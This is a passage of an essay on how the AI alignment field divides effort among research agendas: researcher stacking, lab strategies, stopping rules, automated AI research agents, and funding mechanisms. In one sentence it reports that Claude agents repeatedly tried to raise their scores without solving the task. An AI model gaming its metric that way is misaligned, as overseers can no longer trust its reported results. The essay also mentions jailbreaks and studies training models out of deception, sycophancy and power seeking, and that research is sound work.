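The four-agenda example assumes that 30 people can usefully work on one agenda together. In 2023 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, argued that alignment researchers mostly can't, because they don't "stack," meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people with the vision to lead research each set off in a new direction, and he had tried several times to get such people to lead in the same direction and failed. Paul Christiano's work didn't speed up Yudkowsky's, and John Wentworth's didn't speed up either of theirs. Soares guessed that helpers could make one of these leaders about twice as fast.

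This worried Soares, though he didn't think the researchers were doing anything wrong, since many fields begin this way. In what he called a crappy toy model, every leader's approach works after 30 years of study, so adding leaders can't produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first leader started.

Several commenters replied that separate approaches can save time if nobody knows how long each will take. Suppose each approach takes 30 years on average and has the same chance of succeeding each year until it does. With n independent approaches, the first success comes after an average of 30/n years. Ten leaders working separately would need three years on average, the same as if they had all worked on one approach and their efforts had added up perfectly.

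That assumption is generous, because it allows a leader to succeed in the first week. One commenter suggested that each approach might need some minimum time and still benefit from parallel attempts. If every approach takes at least ten years, plus a random time averaging 20 more, the first success comes after

10 + 20/n years,

which is 12 years with ten leaders and 10.2 with a hundred. Soares's worry and the replies are both right in this version. The first few extra leaders help a lot, and after that almost all the remaining time is work that nobody can do in parallel.

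Soares had discussed such *serial time* before, in *A note about differential technological development*. In his example, very capable AI is 26 years away and alignment needs 25 years of work that has to happen in sequence. Research that brings AI two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes 900 years' worth of work that people could have done in parallel. He thought that observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, and that theory is more serial because it may take a new generation, brought up on half-finished ideas, to see what was wrong with them.

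Hedging is especially harmful to serial work. A theorist who needs 10 uninterrupted years will need at least 20 at half time, and hiring a second half-time theorist won't help.

But Soares's model doesn't imply that everyone should pursue a vision of their own, because some people who could lead would do more good by helping. Suppose very capable AI is 20 years away, and each approach takes a leader exactly 30 years alone or 15 with four helpers. Ten people working alone would finish nothing in time, but the same ten split into two teams of five would finish two approaches.

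How much researchers stack probably depends on the agenda. The people Soares named are mostly theorists, whereas groups working on sparse autoencoders stacked rather well. They reused each other's trained models and turned each other's experiments into standard tests. Some commenters also blamed the online forums where much alignment theory appears, saying that readers there reward a new framework more than a careful extension of someone else's. If the commenters are right, researchers could stack more than they do.

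### What four organizations committed to

Organizations face the same choice on a larger scale, and Anthropic chose to hedge. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three kinds of scenario: optimistic ones, in which existing methods are already largely sufficient; intermediate ones, in which alignment takes a major scientific effort; and pessimistic ones, in which alignment is essentially impossible. Anthropic wanted research that would help most in the intermediate scenarios and would produce evidence for raising the alarm in the pessimistic ones. It described its plans as short-term bets that it was prepared to change.

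However, Anthropic had committed itself to experimenting on the most capable models, and therefore to building them. Changing that commitment would mean changing the company, whereas it can swap one research project for another quite easily.

Anthropic still spreads its effort across many safety teams. According to Arb Research, one of them looks for flaws in the company's own alignment methods. Its interpretability researchers have partly moved to new tools, such as the one in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, but they have not dropped the old ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, includes a new sparse autoencoder variant developed by people in the company's fellowship program.

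Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a narrower bet, spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders in the hope that they would make any internal state of a model readable. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether the technique could do something useful that simpler tools could not. They tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with tricks that were not in the detectors' training data.

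Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity, did this almost perfectly. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team found this disheartening, but it was not enough on its own to make them change course. Other groups' negative results on detection, on removing knowledge from models and on steering them also influenced the decision. Those results were a little less independent than they look, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* has five authors, two of whom also worked on DeepMind's test. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably overinvested. They did not say that everyone should stop,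 and they said that developments such as real progress on the technique's main flaws might bring them back.

By the end of that year the team had generalized the lesson in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends judging research by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal. It still treats fully reverse-engineering networks as "one bet among several." A critic disagreed in *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, arguing that a group that tries both to understand a model and to improve a score will end up pursuing only the score, so it should commit to one. That may be good advice for a team, and it is also a reason for the field to have teams of both kinds.

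MIRI has changed its main strategy several times. In 2017 it moved its main effort from agent foundations to more engineering-heavy research. In 2020 Soares wrote that the newer research had "largely failed," meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. After about two years of looking for better plans, MIRI turned to policy and communications.

The 2024 announcement gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic about a technical solution arriving in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. It had also become more hopeful about governments, after politicians and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. Anyone can check the events behind the second reason, but the first is mostly the judgment of a few people, since MIRI had no experiment like DeepMind's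 that an outsider could repeat.

Some people close to MIRI thought it was giving up its strongest position. One staff member, named only as Lisa, dissented in the announcement, saying that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. A commenter said that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the central problem, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The commenter compared them to nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, and wanted more people to develop their own approaches.

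MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research. It had switched commitments more than it had hedged. If MIRI is right that nobody can solve alignment in time without an international halt, the technical agendas will probably all fail together, and moving researchers among them would do little good.

AE Studio committed itself to variety. It was a software consultancy with a sideline in brain–computer interfaces, and moved into alignment because it expected advanced AI sooner than before. It proposed ten neglected approaches and defended the strategy with some arithmetic. If 100 approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

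1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

AE Studio still describes its strategy as taking many shots on goal. It lends engineers and computing power to researchers so they can quickly find out which ideas work.

The arithmetic is correct but leaves out the minimum number of people each approach needs. If a fair trial takes five people, 50 people can try ten approaches at a time, and the chance that one of the ten is crucial is under 10%. Quick trials let the same people work through more approaches, but they also discard some good ones. If a crucial approach passes its trial only half the time, the chance of finding one among all 100 falls from 63% to 39%. The strategy is also hard to refute, because it predicts that any single approach will probably fail.

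### When hedging is right

An organization large enough to change how the field's effort is distributed should usually hedge by assigning different people to different agendas, rather than by splitting each person's time. Given the four agendas above, a director with 60 people should form two groups of 30 specialists, while a director with 30 should pick one agenda and leave the rest to others. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have enough people to run several specialized teams. But most of their agendas depend on experiments with current kinds of models, so their teams may fail together.

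The value of trying several agendas early in a career depends on how many years remain. Suppose a student will produce two units of work a year on an agenda that suits them and one on an agenda that doesn't, and can't yet tell which of two agendas is which. Picking at random gives an average of 1.5 units a year. Spending the first year trying both produces nothing but reveals the better fit. Over ten years, trying both gives 9 × 2 = 18 units, compared with an average of 15 for picking at random. Over three years, trying both gives 4 units and picking at random averages 4.5. The break-even point is four years, so students who expect very capable AI soon have less reason to try several agendas.

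Moving between agendas is also easier when skills transfer. Google DeepMind's team found that people trained in reverse-engineering networks could apply much of what they knew to other work, such as investigating why a model had misbehaved. A researcher with such skills can hedge easily and also commit more safely, because they can still use those skills on another agenda if the first one fails. Theorists whose concepts make sense only within one framework take a bigger risk.

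Finally, waiting can be worthwhile when a decisive test is near. Suppose a group must choose between agendas A and B, each with a 0.2 chance of being right, and someone else's experiment will show in three months which of them is right, if either is. If the group commits now, it has a 0.2 chance of choosing correctly. If it works a little on both until the result arrives, that chance rises to 0.4, but it commits three months later. The case for waiting is much weaker if the test keeps being delayed, or if everyone who could run it is waiting too.

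Outside these cases, most people who already know an agenda well should commit to it. They can endorse it without believing it is right.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Committing to an agenda indefinitely can waste as much effort as hedging. In the four-agenda example, suppose again that 30 people can settle in one year whether an agenda is right. Two groups that start on A and B, then move to C and D if both prove wrong, have a 0.8 probability of finding the right agenda within two years. If they refuse to move, the probability stays at 0.4.

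Moving on can be right even when the evidence is weaker. If a year's work reveals a correct agenda only half the time, then over two years, two groups that stay on A and B have a 0.3 chance of success, and two groups that move have a 0.4 chance. This assumes the groups that move can start the new agendas at full speed. If they need a year of retraining first, moving gains them nothing by the end of the second year.

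A group can set its *stopping condition* before it starts, while it has little to defend. The condition should specify a result and a date. For example, a group working on debate might agree to stop if, in three experiments over two years, human judges are no more accurate after watching stronger debaters than weaker ones. It helps to have someone outside the group decide whether the condition has been met, since members can always propose another experiment.

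Google DeepMind's team does this for exploratory projects. It sets a time limit in advance, aims for a good signal within two weeks, and drops the project if nothing promising appears. The team recommends checking in with somebody outside the project and allowing at most one fixed-length extension. It makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, part of which once spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before finding something useful. The team thinks that group's early access to new models and unusually good judgment justify looser limits, and doubts that most researchers have either.

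Two weeks is far too short for a whole agenda. Suppose a correct agenda has a 30% chance each year of producing a convincing result, a wrong one never produces any, and the group starts with a 0.2 belief that its agenda is correct. After n years without a result, that belief should be

0.2 × 0.7^n / (0.2 × 0.7^n + 0.8).

This belief falls to 7.9% after three years and 4.0% after five. A group that stops when its belief falls below 5% will therefore give up after five years without results. It will also abandon 17% of correct agendas, because that share produces nothing in the first five years. Only a more patient rule can reduce this share, and it would mean spending more years on wrong agendas.

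The stopping condition also has to measure the right thing. For much of 2024, researchers judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activity, and the scores kept improving. Google DeepMind later thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether the technique could do what the team wanted. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A group that had promised to stop if its reconstruction scores were poor would have kept going.

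Proxy tasks are a better guide, though they share the weakness of all tests on current models. A group that expects its method to work only on later models should say beforehand what kind of model would be a fair test.

A stopping condition should also depend on who else would continue the work. If an agenda needs 30 people to have any chance of success and gains nothing from more, one of 31 can leave without reducing that chance, but losing one of 30 eliminates it. DeepMind's team could step back from sparse autoencoders knowing that dozens of people elsewhere would continue. Far fewer remained when MIRI turned away from agent foundations. The same disappointing evidence can therefore be a good reason to leave a crowded agenda but a poor reason for the last group on a neglected one to leave, at least until it has looked for someone to take over.

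## What happens when research directions are assigned instead of chosen?

Nobody seems to have tried randomly assigning alignment researchers to agendas, and it would be hard to find a hundred willing to spend years on whichever one they were given. AI agents are easier to assign. In April 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between a team of agents that started from different research directions and a team that didn't.

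### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents a problem that resembles scalable oversight. A small model stood in for human supervisors, and a larger one for the system they supervise. The agents had to train the larger model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels, though its only supervision came from the small model, which made many mistakes. In the main test, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

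The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the score is 10/20, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the wrong labels did no harm.

Each team had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments in separate workspaces, and shared their findings and code. On the directed team, each agent's instructions suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The undirected team got no such suggestions.

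The directed team scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two of the researchers had set the human baseline of 0.23 by tuning four published methods for seven days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the undirected team scored "almost triple the human baseline," or a little under 0.69.

Agents without assigned directions outperformed the humans by roughly 0.45, and agents with them gained close to another 0.3. The comparison with humans is uneven, because two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, and these two were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The two agent teams are much more comparable to each other.

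### Measuring variety with entropy

To see whether the agents were trying different things, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles. They then calculated the *Shannon entropy* of the families in use at each moment. If a share p of the agents is working in a family, that family contributes −p × log₂ p, and the entropy is the sum. For nine agents:

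- all in different families: log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits
- seven in one family and two in another: −(7/9) log₂(7/9) − (2/9) log₂(2/9) = 0.76 bits

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally popular families, which is 9 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

The undirected agents quickly converged on a few families of methods, notably self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The directed agents stayed spread out and improved faster.

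Entropy measures variety, and the most varied division isn't always the best one. In the two-agenda example, an even split has the highest possible entropy, 1 bit, but a slightly lower chance of success than the best division, which puts 59 people on A and 41 on B. Entropy also doesn't depend on which agenda has more people. Swapping the two numbers keeps entropy at 0.98 bits but lowers the field's chance of success from 64.8% to 62.5%.

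### Vague directions and rigid plans

During development, Wen and colleagues found that the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning it, writing the code, testing it and running it in full. An agent with a doubtful idea had to carry it through to a full experiment, whereas an agent without the workflow would first run a small test of the assumption the idea depended on.

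Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents then did much worse than with vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. These observations come from development runs that they did not repeat at full scale. The results suggest assigning an area and letting whoever works in it choose the experiments.

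Wen and colleagues report that many research directions they had expected to fail succeeded. They describe five of the agents' methods in detail, and the lowest-scoring one reached 0.62. They chose these examples because they were interesting, so the five are weak evidence of how often an unpromising direction succeeds. But they are a reason to try such directions on a small scale before dropping them.

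The main result comes from only one team per condition. Nine agents who read each other's findings are not nine independent trials, because one lucky discovery can help them all. The published error bands for entropy come from resampling agents within a team, so they don't measure how much entropy would vary from one team to another.

The methods also worked unevenly across tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, while another scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they set up this trial poorly. The agents also tried repeatedly to raise their scores in ways that did not solve the problem.

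### A follow-up that found no benefit

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents that looked for ways to train small models out of ten bad behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior that it closed, averaged over several tests so that a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero.

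For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team, running each kind seven times. Some teams got no human idea, some got one idea shared by all five agents, and some got five different ideas, one per agent. The ideas came from experienced safety researchers.

Teams with five ideas began with a more varied search than teams with one shared idea. Their entropy over eight families of methods started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 evenly used families, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals, in runs of roughly 150. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. None did clearly better than the others, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

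The result for single ideas was the same in a larger comparison across seven of the bad habits, where 30 teams that started from one human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

The August study is better evidence than the April comparison in one respect, because its seven runs show how much teams vary, while the April result may have been partly luck. But the April agents were assigned vague areas, while the August agents were assigned detailed proposals and told to implement them faithfully first, then abandon them if something else clearly worked better. The August teams also began by reading a shared survey of published methods, and they could always see a ranking of every method tried so far.

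Chen and colleagues also tried ruling out obvious methods. In two runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, an agent could test a method only if an AI judge with web search rated it surprising enough. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In a separate audit, where another AI held adversarial conversations with the trained models, the surprising method was instead much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With only one run for each habit, these results suggest at most that ruling out the default doesn't necessarily hurt performance much.

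### When everyone has the same best guess

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to propose similar ideas. Anthropic reports that 98% of the August agents' proposals on sycophancy used a single published technique. People who have read the same papers also converge on similar ideas, but they differ in education, talent and stubbornness.

Suppose only one of eleven families contains an excellent method, and nine agents each start in one family and stay there. An agent's best guess about where to start is right 30% of the time.

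| How the nine agents start | Chance that one is in the right family, if a guess is right 30% of the time | If a guess is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All make the same guess | 30% | 90% |
| Each guesses independently | 96% | Almost 100% |
| Someone assigns nine different families at random | 82% | 82% |

Assigning directions at random uses no judgment, so it does worse than a good shared guess, though it easily beats a poor one. This might explain why assigned directions helped in April but not in August. Most existing methods for the weak-teacher problem scored only around 0.2, so familiar ideas were a poor place to start, while published methods for the August tasks gave the agents more to build on. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

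The example also leaves out that agents can switch approaches. On jailbreaks, the August agents switched as a group partway through, from training on good examples to training on pairs of better and worse answers, once the second approach was doing better.

It is unclear whether agents converge because they think alike or because they read each other's results. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites research in which language models' ideas clustered in narrow regions, and suggests that this may be a property of current models that adding agents won't fix. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) mainly attributes convergence to how agents are connected. In the April study, Claude wrote the skewed pool of ideas before any agent had results to copy, which points toward the model as a cause. Both causes could easily be present at once.

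Hiding agents' results from each other for a while may help if they converge by copying, but if they would all have had the same idea anyway, it just makes them repeat each other's work without knowing it.

### What happens when people search in groups

Experiments with people have mostly varied who can see whose results, not where each person starts. They grew out of a 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Each simulated searcher copied a neighbor who had found a better solution, or tried a small change of its own if no neighbor had. Well-connected groups improved faster, but groups in which information spread slowly ended with better solutions. Zollman's network model shows a similar pattern.

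Real people did not always behave this way. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 online experiments in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), each with 16 people searching for the best solution to a complex problem. Groups in which information spread quickly did better, even on a problem designed to favor slow networks. Mason and Watts explain this partly by the fact that players chose when to explore differently depending on their network, whereas Lazer and Friedman's searchers followed a fixed rule.

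Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found the opposite in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016). In their task, people built complex solutions by adding to earlier ones. Members of fully connected groups copied whoever was most successful, so their solutions became much less varied. Partly separated groups kept pursuing several approaches and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

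Separation therefore seems most useful when the best solution needs parts from several lines of work, because someone has to continue each line until the parts can be combined. Much of alignment may be like that. When the problem is to find one good answer, sharing findings quickly may simply save time.

The August study has one result on sharing among agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum and ranking on the sycophancy task, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This looks more like Mason and Watts's result than Derex and Boyd's, but each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this drop.

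None of this settles whether assignment would work for human researchers. An agent can drop a direction within hours and has no career to protect, whereas a person may need a year to learn an agenda and may work on it halfheartedly if somebody else picked it.

### As AI does more of the research

Agents can cheaply test a neglected idea if there is a reliable way to score it. The April team spent about $2,000 on each starting direction. Researchers who would rather leave an unpromising test to a colleague could give it to an agent instead, and nobody's next job would depend on the result.

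Many agendas have no such score. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research, which involves designing and running experiments, from conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt considers empirical research the most obvious fit for the AI now arriving. Automation could therefore greatly enlarge the agendas that already produce measurable results.

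That doesn't have to hurt the field if people respond by switching agendas. Suppose agents add the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to agenda A in the two-agenda example but can't work on B.

| What the 100 human researchers do | People on A / on B | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Best division without agents | 59 / 41 | 64.8% |
| Stay where they are after agents join A | 59 / 41 | 67.4% |
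| All move to B | 0 / 100 | 69.9% |
| All move to A to work with the agents | 100 / 0 | 50.0% |

A thousand extra workers on A add less than three percentage points if nobody leaves B, because A was already close to its maximum. If they draw everyone away from B, the field is worse off than without them. Wen and colleagues hope for the better outcome, in which agents take over the well-specified problems and people spend more time on vague and risky ones.

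People will also be tempted to ask the agents which agendas deserve more effort. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that human judgment about how to steer a body of research is systematically flawed, so people can't reliably check an AI's answer. They also expect AI research to contain more correlated errors than human research, because the agents share weights, data and training.

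Consulting more copies won't fix this. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.9, nine copies are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent opinions, and a thousand copies are still worth about 1.1. Errors might be less correlated between models from different companies, though these models learn from much of the same text.

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about what happens when people add up such evidence to decide whether a new system is safe. The same problem applies to choosing agendas. If most laboratories took advice from the same few models, they could all neglect the same agenda without copying one another. In the April study, people picked the starting directions. Whoever does this for thousands of agents will act much like a funder who names topics, and any agenda they leave off the list may get no agents.

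## What can funders do to fill the gaps?

Human researchers are harder to direct than AI agents, but most of them need funding. Funders can therefore change how the field divides its effort without telling anyone what to work on.

### What a funder can see and do

Each applicant knows their own plans and those of a few colleagues. A large funder reads hundreds of proposals, so it learns which agendas attract many applicants and which attract almost none. Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated scientists crowded onto the easier project because they lacked this kind of information.

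A funder can also pay for work that does little for a researcher's career. Kummerfeld and Zollman thought risky, unpopular research might need this sort of encouragement. Suppose researchers competing for credit in the two-agenda example have settled with 79 on A and 21 on B. If a funder paid for ten more people, they would raise the field's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points if they worked on A and by 2.8 points if they worked on B.

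A funder can also move people in groups. In the four-agenda example, where 15 people would have had to move together, a funder could hire all 15 with one grant.

### When one funder pays for most of it

The same power can do harm if one funder has most of it. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of philanthropic funders, gives these rough figures:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
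|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Others listed | About $30 million | About $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient gave about 72% of the money in 2025 and will give about 56% in 2026. Some rows may count the same dollars twice, and several of the 2026 figures are guesses. The table also leaves out most government money and everything AI companies spend on their own researchers, so Coefficient's share of the whole field's budget is smaller.

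Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives slightly different combined totals for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. Its technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

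When one funder supplies this much money, the field can neglect whatever that funder overlooks. In 2025 an applicant Coefficient turned down had to compete for the roughly $150 million that everyone else on the list gave. Researchers who need money will also propose what they expect the largest funder to like, and as a result the funder may never see the ideas it would have rejected.

A grant can also replace money that would have come anyway. Suppose a large funder was about to pay for ten people to work on B, but a small funder pays for them first. If the large funder then pays for ten more people on A instead, the small funder will believe it added 2.8 points to the field's chance of success when it added 0.4.

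This concern came up recently in global health. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about as much as GiveWell expected to grant that year. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that the gift matters for other donors, and notes that GiveWell had already lowered its funding threshold from eight times its benchmark to six. Smaller donors would then mostly be paying for projects closer to the threshold. Alignment funders can reduce this problem by telling each other what they plan to support.

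### Topic lists and open calls

The most direct way for funders to fill a gap is to request proposals for work on it. In 2025 Coefficient requested proposals in 21 areas of technical safety and set aside roughly $40 million, with more available if the applications were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). Researchers can learn from a list like this that somebody will pay for work they might have thought unfundable. Coefficient's staff also approach people to interest them in neglected topics.

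But writing a list takes a lot of reading and many conversations with outside experts, as MATS describes. Both sources cover existing agendas best, so a list can easily repeat the field's current opinion in more detail. In the experiments with AI agents, vague directions also worked better than detailed ideas, which is some reason for funders to name areas and let applicants propose the projects.

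An open call lets applicants choose even the research area. The UK AI Security Institute launched a large fund of this kind, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, set two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It invited researchers who had never considered alignment. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. A sponsor can help an outsider avoid well-known mistakes, but one with strong opinions may also make unusual proposals more conventional.

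By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, averaging about £450,000 each, and a second round that summer. But the UK AI Security Institute has since posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grant programs. This could be a serious problem for a mathematician who moved into alignment on a first grant and needs a second to finish the work.

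### OpenAI's case for uncorrelated work

OpenAI supplied $7.5 million of the fund, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why it funds outside research even though it has its own alignment teams. OpenAI is well placed to do research that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but it doesn't think companies have such an advantage in many other kinds of research. It also thinks progress toward human-level AI may depend on breakthroughs that change which alignment methods are useful. If the dominant methods stop working, the field will need people outside the companies who have been doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work."

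This is the argument for agenda B, made by an organization that works mostly on A. The fund's topics fit this argument fairly well, since they include complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, and theory has become a very small part of safety research at machine learning conferences.

OpenAI had no say in which projects the Alignment Project selected. Its money let the fund support more of those its reviewers had already approved. This keeps OpenAI's preferences from affecting which applicants get funded, but it also means that nobody chose the extra projects because they differed from OpenAI's own research. The Alignment Project has sixteen backers, including Anthropic and Microsoft, and they all rely on the same selection process. If its reviewers undervalue a research agenda, adding more backers won't correct that.

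### Letting more people say yes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, does nearly the opposite, with few donors and several evaluators. In its S-process, each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. An evaluator might value an applicant's first $100,000 highly and the fifth $100,000 very little. Software then calculates how each evaluator would spend a separate budget, and the donors decide how much money to entrust to each evaluator. The fund designed the process to favor applications that excite one evaluator over those that all of them mildly like.

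Suppose a good but unfamiliar proposal has a 30% chance of convincing any one evaluator. If five evaluators judge independently and any of them can fund it, its chance rises to

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%.

Suppose a good proposal has a 30% chance of convincing each of five independent evaluators. It gets funded 83% of the time if any one of them can approve it, but only 0.2% of the time if all five have to agree. However, a bad proposal with a 10% chance of convincing each evaluator also gets funded 41% of the time when one approval is enough. That may be acceptable when a bad project only wastes a modest grant, but not when it could do harm.

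Even a funder with one budget can require fewer approvals. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. If each approver independently accepts half of unusual proposals, requiring one approval instead of three raises an unusual proposal's chance of approval from one in eight to one in two.

*Regranting* goes further by giving individuals small budgets to spend as they like. In 2025, 13 regrantors at the funding platform Manifund gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that each person knows of a few good opportunities that others miss, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000.

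Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research organization that got $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023, when it was starting out. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, an alignment organization that received a $160 million grant from Coefficient in 2026. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return.

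That number measures fundraising, not research, and Manifund picked the example because it turned out well. It is also a poor measure of how well regrantors fill gaps. The return is large because the regrantors found, three years early, something that Coefficient, the field's largest funder, would come to like. Regrantors who found good work that Coefficient never came to appreciate would show no return. Manifund also reports that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI labs, who may share some of the same blind spots.

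Small grants can't meet every need, because some agendas achieve little below a minimum scale. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, by contrast, is more than four times as large as the Alignment Project's fund for 60 projects, at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes plans to bring theorists and experimenters together in teams, with enough computing power to automate part of the theory. Of the total, $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution will also pass on a small part of the money as grants. The money may well rescue a kind of rigorous research that had been shrinking relative to the rest of the field. However, Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, so the work could end if that foundation changed its mind.

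### Drawing lots

Some people want to take part of the choice away from evaluators. Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape of possible projects, where height represents how much a project would contribute. Simulated scientists receive grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, its holder tries to move to the best neighboring square, but must compete for money with newcomers who propose projects at random places on the landscape.

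Avin compared several ways of choosing among the candidates over 50 simulated years:

- *Peer review* picks the best proposals, but only from those within two squares of something a scientist has already worked on.
- A *lottery* picks at random.
- *Triage* spends half the money on the best familiar proposals and half on a lottery among unfamiliar ones.
- A closed shop renews everyone's grant and admits no newcomers.

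He also included an all-knowing funder as a benchmark. He based the limit of two squares roughly on a finding by Boudreau and colleagues that reviewers in their study gave much lower scores to proposals once more than 70% of their key terms were new to the literature.

On landscapes of at least 100 by 100 squares, the lottery and triage did much better than peer review. Peer review fell behind because the landscape changes. A finished project yields nothing more. A major discovery makes similar projects less novel and creates a new hill elsewhere, often where reviewers can't see it. With all these changes in the model, the lottery and triage did about as well on large landscapes as the all-knowing funder. When reviewers could see four or five squares away, triage still did somewhat better than peer review.

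Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealized model. All the scientists in it are equally able, for example, and each result is an average of only five runs. The lottery also renewed few grants, which does no harm in the simulation but would ruin the work of a theorist who needs ten uninterrupted years. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* (Sakamoto, 2023) extends the model to compare lotteries with giving every scientist a small, steady income, which might suit long-term work better.

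The biggest difficulty with using a lottery in alignment is that applicants have taken the same courses and worked with the same mentors, whereas Avin's newcomers appear at random all over the landscape. If 80 of 100 acceptable applications are for agenda A, a lottery will give A about 80% of the grants, because it removes the reviewers' bias but not the applicants'. A funder could hold separate draws for different agendas, but someone would then have to decide which agendas to list.

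*Mavericks and Lotteries* describes three science funding programs, two in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, that select novel ideas partly by lottery. An alignment funder would probably do best to reject proposals that are dangerous or clearly hopeless, fund the few that reviewers are sure about, and draw lots among the rest.

### Dividing a budget among outlooks

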